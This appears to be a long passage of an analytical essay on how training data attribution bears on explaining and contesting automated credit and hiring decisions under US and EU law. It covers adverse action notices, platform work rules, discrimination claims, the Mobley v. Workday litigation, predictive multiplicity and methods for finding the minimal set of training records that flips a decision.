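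But the influential borrowers may share facts that the model never used. If most of the 420 rented their homes and the model doesn't score housing, "you rent your home" would be a false reason, and Regulation B allows only factors that the system scored. A search for shared facts can also miss the real reason. In the three-loan lender's case, the most influential borrower had three loans and the applicant had two, so a search for an exact match would find nothing, even though the number of loans was the only reason for the refusal.

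Comparing the loans that raised the score with those that lowered it doesn't solve the problem. On the card, the two groups differed mainly in savings, so a lender relying on the comparison would give savings as a principal reason, even though savings had little effect on this applicant's score. The notice would also omit the two factors that mattered most, time in the job and the card balance.

The lender can catch these mistakes by testing each candidate reason on the applicant. It can compare the applicant's points with an average, as the commentary describes, or change the relevant fact in the application and see how far the score moves. But a lender that does this for every factor already has its reasons and doesn't need the attribution to write the notice. The conversion adds nothing to what the applicant receives if the model is a simple scorecard, though it can help the lender find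 combinations of factors worth testing in a more complicated model.

### The EU's new rules on consumer credit

The EU also gives applicants for consumer credit a specific right to an explanation. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes the rights to get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, to express a view, and to have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

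This right is broader than the GDPR's. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that automated processing need only be "involved", so an applicant can use the right even if a loan officer made the decision. Górski also argues that it displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, since that article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right. That is plausible for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive doesn't cover mortgages, so Article 86 could still apply to them.

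The word "logic" comes from the GDPR, and Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to its meaning. If the courts agree, the explanation will mostly concern how the lender used the applicant's own data. Attribution is slightly more likely to be relevant to the word "risks". One risk of automated scoring is that the model learned from too few similar borrowers, or from bad records. A lender that knew an applicant's score depended on 30 loans from one branch could reasonably mention this as a risk of the processing. It wouldn't have to show the loans themselves. No court appears to have decided whether "risks" covers this kind of dependence.

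A directive binds member states, so applicants normally rely on the national law that implements it. Germany's implementing act puts most of the directive into the Civil Code and also contains section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, the scoring rule with its list of required disclosures. The Bundestag committee that revised the bill in April 2026 noted that the directive generally doesn't let member states set stricter or weaker rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union will therefore ultimately decide what "explanation" means in Article 18(8).

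The committee's reasoning also indicates how much detail German lawmakers expected under section 37a. To explain how informative a score is, the committee suggested giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well the scores separate people who pay from people who don't, and comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population. Neither requires training data attribution. The committee estimated that companies would handle about 20,000 challenges to scores a year, each taking 15 minutes, including finding the data and writing the reply. A full set of retraining tests for a disputed loan doesn't fit into that estimate, even if a computer does most of the work.

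Section 37a also makes it riskier to draw reasons for a refusal from influential training loans. A score that relies on the section's exception to the ban on automated decisions can't use the applicant's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts. Influential borrowers could easily share an age group or a postal district. A lender that gave that shared feature as a reason would be telling the applicant, perhaps wrongly, that it had used forbidden data.

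### Whether applicants need a justification instead

Górski thinks lawyers and computer scientists have been looking for the wrong kind of explanation. The argument distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and a line of reasoning that connects them, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired or what mood they were in. A court that relies on an expert can't justify its judgment just by saying that the expert had decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

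On this view, technical explanations describe how the machine reached its result, and developers designed them for other developers. Sending them to consumers creates what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. Górski argues that even if a company disclosed its source code, its model's weights and the specific training data, a consumer couldn't act on them without an explanation of how they relate to the case.

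The argument for this is stronger than the evidence. Górski relies partly on studies in which lawyers struggled to interpret highlighted text or found technical explanations of tax cases unlike anything they normally worked with. The participants were lawyers rather than refused borrowers, and "length of employment" is much easier to understand than highlighted text. But the claim about training data fits the user studies in which people objected to judging one applicant by what others had done.

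The strongest reply is that a justification can be persuasive without being true of the decision. A bank could write that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low for the monthly payments, and cite its duty to lend responsibly. If the model's score was in fact low because the applicant had been in the job only a short time, a pay rise might not change the decision. A judge's reasons have legal force because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad, but a bank's model will produce the same score whatever the bank's letter contains.

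US law takes the opposite approach to Górski's on this point. In the example of the old car, the lender must disclose the factor that actually lowered the score, even if it can't justify using that factor. This may puzzle the applicant, but it exposes a factor that the lender might struggle to defend and would have good reason to leave out if it could choose its own justification.

Górski still proposes that lenders use technical methods to find out how the system works, and that a person turn the results into an explanation the consumer can use. The best explanation for an applicant gives the actual factors first and then the lender's grounds for using them. Attribution is more useful for the second part. If a bank justifies counting short employment against applicants by saying that past borrowers with new jobs often defaulted, someone can check which loans support that statement and whether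 those borrowers really defaulted.

### What a lender can do with attribution internally

An adverse action notice can be accurate even when the model behind it is wrong. In the three-loan example, a clerk's error in recording the third borrower's loss could turn an approval into a refusal. The notice would still correctly give the number of existing loans as the principal reason, because the model scored that number. Following Regulation B's rules on reasons wouldn't reveal the mistake, but an attribution would rank the faulty record first.

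A lender can make this a routine check. Each month, its staff could pick 100 refusals that cite the most common factor in its notices and check the 50 defaults that most influenced those scores against the original payment records. All the loan files stay inside the bank. After correcting any false defaults and retraining the model, the lender should score the refused applicants again.

Testing for discrimination works in a similar way, except that the lender attributes the difference between two groups' scores. If group A's average risk score is higher than group B's, then

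influence of a record on the gap = its average influence on group A's scores − its average influence on group B's scores

The same formula works for a batch of loans, provided that the lender removes the whole batch and retrains. Suppose group A averages 44% and group B 36%, a gap of 8 points. When the lender retrains without 3,000 loans arranged by one chain of car dealers, the averages are 41% and 36.5%, so the gap falls to 4.5 points. The lender can then examine those loans, and might discover that the dealers had charged customers in group A higher interest rates, which made more of them default. Those defaults are real, so a search for wrong labels would have missed the problem, and a list of the model's main factors probably would have too.

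US lenders generally can't ask about race on applications for loans other than mortgages, so they would have to estimate it, and errors in the estimates could distort the measured gap. Removing the dealers' loans might also make the model worse at predicting defaults.

The CFPB's 2026 rule has weakened the legal incentive to run such tests. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The practice was allowed if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet with less harm. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

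The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and in October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC points out that disparate-impact claims are still possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other credit under some state laws. In those cases, attribution could help a lender look for a less harmful model. For example, the lender could retrain with less weight on the dealers' loans and check whether the predictions are still good enough.

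The amended Regulation B still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or sex. A lender that discovers through attribution that a criterion acts as a stand-in, and keeps using it, may be creating evidence against itself, although knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it.

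## Explaining hiring and workplace decisions

A US lender must give reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal law requires an employer to tell a rejected applicant why someone else got the job. Some states and cities have begun to fill this gap. In the EU, applicants and workers can use the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act and, if they work through an app, a directive on platform work.

Some applicants also want to prove that the employer discriminated. This takes different evidence from an explanation of one person's case, because proof of discrimination usually depends on how the employer treated many people.

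### Platform workers in the EU

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives people who work through platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers, a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, so a platform can't avoid the duty by involving a human. A platform that suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

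Platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their systems, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects decisions. A feature-based explanation meets this requirement well, but a list of training records about other workers doesn't, for the same reason that it fails the GDPR's standard.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* sets out. Before that date, CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary hadn't started. A courier in a country that missed the deadline normally can't enforce the directive against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR.

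Drivers have already used the GDPR in this way. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on requests from Uber and Ola drivers for their own data and the criteria the companies had applied to them. It found that human involvement in some of Uber's account closures for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. It also ordered both companies to disclose more about their automated decisions, including Ola's scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

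In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when the French authority, the CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human intervention. Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

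If Uber closed a driver's account because of ten customer ratings, those ratings would be data about the driver, so showing them to the driver would not be training data attribution. Training records would matter if a model had learned to identify fraud from earlier cases. A driver accused of taking detours to inflate fares could then reasonably ask whether the drivers in those cases had really committed fraud.

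### State and city laws in the US

Several US laws now give applicants information about automated hiring tools, but they mostly don't require reasons for a rejection.

| Law | Applies from | What the applicant or worker learns | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | On request, the logic of the tool as applied to them, and how the employer used the result | No right to see records |
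| California civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | No explanation | Employers must keep data used to develop or customise a tool for them for four years |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, what the employer decided and the tool's role | Developers describe the categories of data to employers |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | 1 January 2026 | That the employer uses AI for decisions such as hiring or dismissal | No disclosure |
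| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Before use, that the employer will use a tool and which characteristics it assesses | No disclosure, but a yearly bias audit |

California's privacy rules come closest to a duty to explain. They apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives their starting date, citing the law firm White & Case. The rules use the word "logic", which raises the same question as in the GDPR. They connect it to how the tool processed the applicant's own information, which again favours a feature-based explanation.

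Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required employers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. After a postponement, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a pending lawsuit by x.AI could still delay the new law.

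The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), no longer requires the employer to give principal reasons. An applicant who asks for more can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can also correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, but the law doesn't require anyone to disclose those factors to the applicant. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

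The reviewer must consider relevant, available evidence and can't simply defer to the score. An attribution could be part of that evidence, for example if it showed that the score depended heavily on a few old files from a different kind of job. But an attribution requires the training data, and Colorado's record-keeping rules mention only such things as version identifiers and change logs, which an employer must keep for three years. California's civil rights regulations are more useful here because they cover the data used to customise the tool.

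### Hiring scores as consumer reports

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores job applicants for large employers, to get applicants more information through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold secretly compiled dossiers and scored each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and that the dossiers and scores are undisclosed consumer reports. In their complaint, they say the data include social media profiles, location and online activity.

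If the plaintiffs are right that a hiring score is a consumer report, an employer that uses one would have to give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reported in April that the case had moved to federal court. The consumer report question, the main one in the case, was still open.

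Even if the applicants won, they would probably not get access to training records. The Act lets people see and correct information about themselves, but the records that led the model to give someone a 2 instead of a 4 are mostly about other people.

### Two ways to prove discrimination

US law has two main kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the claimant has to prove that an employer intentionally treated someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact claims, which the CFPB has dropped from its credit rules, challenge neutral practices and don't require proof of intent. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

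Suppose an accounting firm's screening tool passes 350 of 1,000 applicants under 40 (35%) but only 200 of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over (20%). If the tool's underlying pass rate were the same for both groups, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. A claimant can show this from the results, without examining the model.

In most disparate-impact cases, the firm can still defend itself by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can then reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked. In age cases, the firm only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

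In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order doesn't stop applicants from suing.

### What attribution could add to the statistics

The results can show that a tool disadvantages older applicants, but not where the tool learned to do so. Attribution might help to prove that it learned from earlier discrimination. The argument has four premises:

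1. Managers rejected some past applicants because of a protected trait.
2. The employer trained its model on those decisions.
3. Those decisions lowered the scores of present applicants with the same trait.
4. The employer rejected present applicants because of their scores.

If all four are true, past discrimination caused some of the present rejections. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built such a program in the 1980s. The school trained the program on its old admissions files, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because earlier admissions staff had done so.

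Attribution provides evidence only that past decisions lowered current scores. It can't show why a manager rejected someone ten years ago. To show that, the claimant needs emails, witnesses, or a comparison of how managers treated equally qualified people.

Bias can also come from what a company chooses to predict, not only from unfair past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition disadvantages them even when every record of lateness is correct. An attribution would return accurate records, even though the fault would be in the company's definition.

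An employer could reasonably object to blaming a single record when each of thousands of past decisions affects a score only slightly. The claimant can instead test a whole group of decisions by changing them together and retraining the model. Group effects also tend to vary less between training runs, so a court should give more weight to the effect of a large group of decisions, averaged over 20 runs, than to a list of single records from one run.

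Claimants can prove the basic claim of disparate impact without training data attribution, and a claimant with good data on results should use those first. Attribution becomes useful when the dispute turns to alternatives. If the firm says its tool is necessary, the claimant could retrain it without the tainted decisions and show that the new version selects good accountants just as well, with a smaller gap between groups.

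Training data attribution could also help divide blame between an employer and its vendor. Under Colorado's new law, when an automated decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, the court allocates fault between the developer (here, the vendor) and the deployer (the employer) according to their relative fault. If a gap in outcomes between groups disappears when the vendor removes its shared training data, that suggests the vendor is at fault. If it disappears when the employer's own past decisions are removed, that suggests the employer is.

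Attribution is weaker evidence of disparate treatment because that claim depends on intent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for a dismissal when a biased supervisor acted intending to cause it, even if someone else made the final decision. Attribution might link a model's rejection of an older accountant in 2026 to a manager's rejection of a different one in 2016, but that manager wasn't trying to cause the later rejection. The claimant would do better to show that the firm knew what its model had learned and kept using it.

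### Ten influential records

Suppose the accounting firm trained its tool on 6,000 past applications, each marked "hired" or "rejected" by a manager. The tool uses years of experience but not age. It gives a 54-year-old applicant with 28 years' experience and the required certificate a score of 46, and the pass mark is 50. In a lawsuit, a court lets the applicant's expert see the training file. The expert finds that these ten records lowered the score most:

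| Age | Years of experience | Certificate | Manager's decision | Change in score without this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 31 | Yes | Rejected | +0.12 |
| 55 | 29 | Yes | Rejected | +0.11 |
| 29 | 5 | Yes | Hired | +0.11 |
| 58 | 33 | No | Rejected | +0.10 |
| 52 | 27 | Yes | Rejected | +0.10 |
| 61 | 36 | Yes | Rejected | +0.10 |
| 31 | 6 | Yes | Hired | +0.09 |
| 54 | 26 | No | Rejected | +0.09 |
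| 56 | 30 | Yes | Rejected | +0.09 |
| 49 | 24 | Yes | Rejected | +0.09 |

The list doesn't prove age discrimination, even though it contains eight rejected people aged 49 or over and two successful applicants of about 30. Records similar to an applicant's often influence the score most, so an applicant with 28 years' experience could get a list of older people even if the managers had always been fair. Two of the eight also lacked the certificate, a lawful reason to reject them. The ten records don't explain the result either, because the score would rise only to about 47 without them.

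The expert can conclude that these past rejections counted against the applicant, but not that the managers discriminated. To investigate discrimination, the expert has to look at the whole training file. Among past applicants with the certificate, managers hired 30% of those with less than ten years' experience (300 of 1,000), but only 12% of those with more than 20 years (33 of 273). This comparison doesn't require attribution, and it is much better evidence of bias than the ten records. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as higher salary demands.

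Deleting the 240 rejections of certified people with long experience would tend to raise the applicant's score whether those rejections were fair or not. So reviewers who can't see anyone's age or length of experience reassess them, along with the 700 rejections of certified applicants with less than ten years' experience. They find that the firm's own criteria would have favoured hiring 50 of the 240 and 20 of the 700. The expert corrects those decisions in the training file and retrains the tool 20 times.

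The applicant's average score rises to 51, and the applicant reaches the pass mark in 17 of the 20 runs, compared with none when the expert retrains on the original file. The share of older applicants who pass rises from 20% to 27%, while the share of younger ones falls from 35% to 34%.

The expert now has fairly good evidence that inconsistent past decisions caused this applicant to fail the screen and accounted for about half the gap between the groups. The evidence depends on how well the reviewers judged the old files. It doesn't prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or that the applicant would have got the job, since passing the screen only leads to an interview. The remaining gap, 27% against 34%, needs another explanation.

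### Whether claimants can get the data

*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring, shows how hard such a test would be to run. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join.

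Mobley had argued that the tools relied on "biased training data". Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, for instance if a tool was trained on each employer's staff. The court didn't accept this as a reason to keep the claims apart. Such differences would still complicate attribution, because the influential records at one employer would reveal little about a tool trained on another employer's staff.

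The case is still far from a verdict. In January 2026, Judge Rita Lin cancelled the deadline for asking the court to certify a class and criticised the applicants' lawyers for doing little to gather evidence. In June, she let the applicants' claims under California law continue. On 6 July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, though two federal appeals courts have held that they can't.

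The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has not ordered Workday to hand over training records in either of its main rulings on evidence. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) records that Mobley wanted, among other things, internal audit data, applicant-flow figures at several companies, documents about how Workday develops its services, and data on the group membership of people in the bias-testing set, which Workday said didn't exist. The court ordered nothing at that stage.

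*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains the ruling of 29 May 2026. The court held that Workday doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain those data on demand. Some customers had already told the applicants to ask Workday instead. The court did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools as its customers, so the reports could help show what it knew about disparities.

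The court also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, the court accepted that the data had "probative value". Favro thinks companies may be able to protect training data in the same way if lawyers direct the work.

If legal privilege covered attributions, a company could have its lawyers commission one and keep an unfavourable result confidential. The argument for privilege is less convincing for the original training file, which engineers usually assemble to build a product and not to get legal advice. For the same reason, an attribution that engineers run to improve a model should be harder to keep confidential.

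EU law gives rejected applicants a little more leverage. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had turned down twice. It held that EU discrimination law doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may count the employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. An employer that refuses to disclose anything about how it trained its screening tool might face the same inference, although the Court has not ruled on training data.

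## Using attribution to contest a decision

A rejected applicant who can't prove discrimination may still be able to show that the decision was a mistake. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and asking the decision-maker to change it. By contrast, someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a better one next time, for instance by paying off a credit card.

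Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and challenge require different information. Recourse depends on facts applicants can change, while a challenge often depends on facts they can't, such as their age. Recourse also assumes that the bank and the applicant cooperate. In a challenge their interests conflict, and the bank may prefer that nobody finds the error. Attribution can help only with a challenge, because it traces a decision to other people's loans, which applicants can't change.

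### What Article 22(3) guarantees

When a bank automates a loan decision on the basis of a contract or the applicant's consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the applicant at least three rights: to have a human step in, to express a point of view, and to contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what evidence the applicant can see, how strong the challenge has to be, who judges it, or what the bank must do if it succeeds.

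*The explanation dialogues* (2025), following the legal scholar Bayamlıoğlu, reads the right to contest as a duty to give people a way to challenge decisions and get an adequate response. There is little practice to show what counts as adequate. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that hardly anyone had applied the EU's earlier rule on automated decisions.

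Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. The difference matters for attribution because applicants normally can't see the training data. If a bank demands proof of a bad training record before it will look for one, applicants can't use their right to contest errors caused by such records.

### Errors about the applicant and errors nearby

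Freiesleben, Meding and König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what a challenge has to show. They hold decision-makers to their own standards, so the applicant doesn't have to argue that the bank's policy is unfair. For the applicant with the 62% risk score, at a bank that refuses loans above 50%, their four levels look like this:

| Level | What the applicant would show | Evidence that can support it |
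|---|---|---|
| Normative | "I would have repaid the loan" | Relevant facts that the bank overlooked |
| Epistemic | "My true data don't support a risk above 50%" | Wrong facts about the applicant, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | "The model makes a wrong decision about someone with nearly the same data" | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccurate | "The model's risk estimate is wrong for someone with nearly the same data" | LIME |

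Only the first two levels give the bank a reason to reverse the refusal. Common explanation methods reach only the lower two levels, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had held their job for one more week. People with such similar data should usually get the same decision, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake could be approving the imaginary applicant rather than refusing the real one. Sometimes there is no mistake, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old.

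LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for many slightly altered versions of the application. It might show that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, which sounds wrong. If it is wrong, the model's risk estimates are off for some of those versions, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors might produce the rule that the bank refuses nearly everyone with a similar application and a card balance above €5,000. An applicant who believes that a high income justifies approval could conclude that the model misjudges some people with a high income and a balance that large, but wouldn't know whether it had misjudged them.

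Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals in cases of discrimination. If changing only the applicant's race would have changed the decision, that is a reason to demand a review, even if the model is otherwise accurate. The two papers don't really conflict here, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside.

### Wrong facts and overlooked evidence

The simplest ground for reversing a decision is a wrong fact about the applicant. If the bank recorded a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, and the model would approve the loan without it, the refusal is no longer justified. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that decision-makers show people the data used about them and let them test a limited number of altered applications. Huang and Grote suggest the more direct check of asking applicants to confirm that their data are correct and then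 running the application again.

The second ground is evidence that was not in the model's input. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts, and a loan applicant can produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. The bank probably has no model that uses the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters. Article 22(3) supports this ground because it lets people express their point of view.

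Applicants can use both grounds without any training data attribution, and should normally try them first.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity is the third ground. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way on the same loans, all about equally accurate, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. If the applicant's data justify approval, the other 70 models are wrong. If the data justify refusal, the 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

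chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound assuming that the applicant's data are correct and that the model in use is effectively a random draw, meaning the bank has no good reason to prefer it to the others. The 100 models also have to be a random sample, chosen without looking at the applicant's case. Otherwise a bank could pick 100 near-identical models that all reject the applicant.

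However, the 30% describes the random choice of a model, before anyone knows what the chosen model decides. It isn't the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If the loan should be refused, the bank's model was correct, no matter how many other models would have approved it. The bound is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan automatically.

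Such disagreement may affect only a minority of people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models to replace a risk tool used in Catalan prisons. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement disproportionately affected minority groups.

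Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, which they call a "built-in appeal". This rule wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for single models that they had optimised for accuracy. But it missed 31% of those who returned, compared with 17% for the single models. The rule follows the criminal-law principle that doubt should favour the accused. That principle doesn't obviously apply to lending, and a bank would make more bad loans if it approved every applicant accepted by at least one of 100 models.

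When a loan officer makes the final decision, disagreement between models matters only if it changes what the officer does. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found hardly any evidence on this in earlier research and set up a field experiment in college admissions to test it.

### The argument from a bad training record

Freiesleben and colleagues don't analyse attribution, and a false record about a past borrower doesn't fit any of their three grounds. It isn't a fact about the applicant, and their argument from wrong facts takes for granted that the model is correct. But their framework suggests how an applicant could use such a record:

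1. Certain past loans strongly influenced the refusal.
2. The bank's records of those loans are wrong, unlawfully held or biased.
3. If the bank had corrected or removed those records before training, it would have approved the applicant.
4. The bank should therefore reopen the decision.

Attribution can support the first premise, and does so best for simple models and large groups of loans. But if retraining proves the third premise, the first hardly needs separate proof. In this argument, attribution is mainly useful for narrowing the search, so that staff can check 100 past loans instead of 100,000 against the original payment records.

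The second premise needs evidence from outside the model. The clearest case is a repaid loan recorded as a default. Unlawfully held records are a weaker basis for a challenge. If the bank should have deleted a former customer's file years ago, that customer can demand its erasure under the GDPR, but the applicant can't do so for them. If the customer really did default, the record is also accurate evidence about lending, and the breach of the customer's privacy doesn't show that the bank misjudged the applicant. A biased record can be accurate too, as when a borrower defaulted because a dealer had charged a discriminatory interest rate. The applicant then has to show that the record is misleading about the risk.

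To support the third premise, the bank has to retrain the model many times, because a borderline decision can change between training runs by chance. A false record alone shows only that the model is slightly wrong somewhere, which puts it on the lowest of the four levels. Suppose 12 of 100 models trained on the original file would approve the applicant. Staff then correct 40 false defaults and 9 loans wrongly marked as repaid. If 91 of 100 models trained on the corrected file approve the applicant, that is strong evidence that the errors caused the refusal.

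Staff have to look for errors that helped the applicant as well as errors that counted against the applicant. If they check only the defaults that counted against the applicant, their corrections will tend to bias the test towards approval.

The fourth premise is easier to reach here than with predictive multiplicity, where there is equal reason to trust the model that approves and the model that refuses. There is less reason to trust a model trained on known errors than one trained on the corrected file, so the bank can no longer rely on the old refusal.

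### The smallest set of records that flips a decision

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) proposes contesting decisions by automatically looking for the smallest set of training records whose removal would reverse a prediction. The method ranks the records with influence functions, then adds them to the set one by one until their combined estimated effect would push the prediction across the cut-off. A second version repeats the search within that set to make it smaller. Retraining the model without those records then shows whether the prediction flips.

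Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the training records whose outcomes would have to be changed, for example from "defaulted" to "repaid", to flip a prediction. Su and colleagues used their Wrapper Boxes to search for records whose removal would flip it.

| Method | Data | Cases with a confirmed flip | Records in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
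| Removal (Yang, Jain and Wallace) | Five text tasks, each with 6,920 to 18,000 training records | 8% to 91% | 134 to 569 on average |
| Relabelling (Yang, Xu and Yu) | 21,120 loans | 49% | 67 on average |
| Nearest-neighbour Wrapper Box | Toxic statements | 100% | Median 211 |
| Nearest-neighbour Wrapper Box | Sentence pairs | 100% | Median 77.5 |
| Decision-tree Wrapper Box | Toxic statements | 12% | Median 24 |
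| Decision-tree Wrapper Box | Sentence pairs | 3% | Median 89 |

Estimates made without retraining can be badly wrong. When Su and colleagues ran the faster version of the removal method on the sentence pairs, it proposed a set in 90% of cases, but retraining confirmed the flip in fewer than 1%. They suggest this is because the method assumes two possible outcomes, and this task has more.

Occasionally, removing a single training record is enough to change a decision. In one of the examples from Yang, Jain and Wallace, a grading model didn't give an A to an essay about a cyclist, but would have if its training data hadn't included one essay about the mood of a memoir. They suggest that the student could call the memoir essay irrelevant and ask for a better grade. This argument isn't very convincing, because nobody had graded the memoir essay wrongly, and most of the other training essays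 probably had little to do with the cyclist either. The example does show that the grade was fragile, which is a reason for a teacher to read the student's essay.

### Why many flips prove little

The nearest-neighbour model's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the method removes records that support the decision until the vote among the remaining records reverses it. This works on correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

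Suppose a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default from 100 similar past borrowers, 60 of whom defaulted, and refuses the loan because 60% is above its limit. Removing 20 of the defaulters would lower the estimate to 40 out of 80, or 50%, which is within the limit. But if those 20 people really defaulted, removing them just hides evidence. If ten of the 60 had actually repaid, correcting their records would also lower the estimate to 50% (50 out of 100), and the applicant would have a real complaint.

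The example also shows why relabelling needs fewer changes than removal. On the loan data, removal took between 440 and 965 records on average, depending on the method, compared with 67 for relabelling. But the original labels on those loans may have been correct, and changing 67 true defaults to "repaid" is falsification. Yang, Xu and Yu warn that someone could use their method to overturn fair decisions.

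They also tested how well these lists find errors. They deliberately gave 30% of the loans the wrong outcome, then produced lists for people whom the resulting model misjudged. On average, the relabelling lists contained about 12 false records and 23 correct ones, so about a third of each list was false, hardly more than in the file as a whole. The removal lists were about twice as long, but roughly 60% of their records were false, so they would have been the better guide for staff looking for errors.

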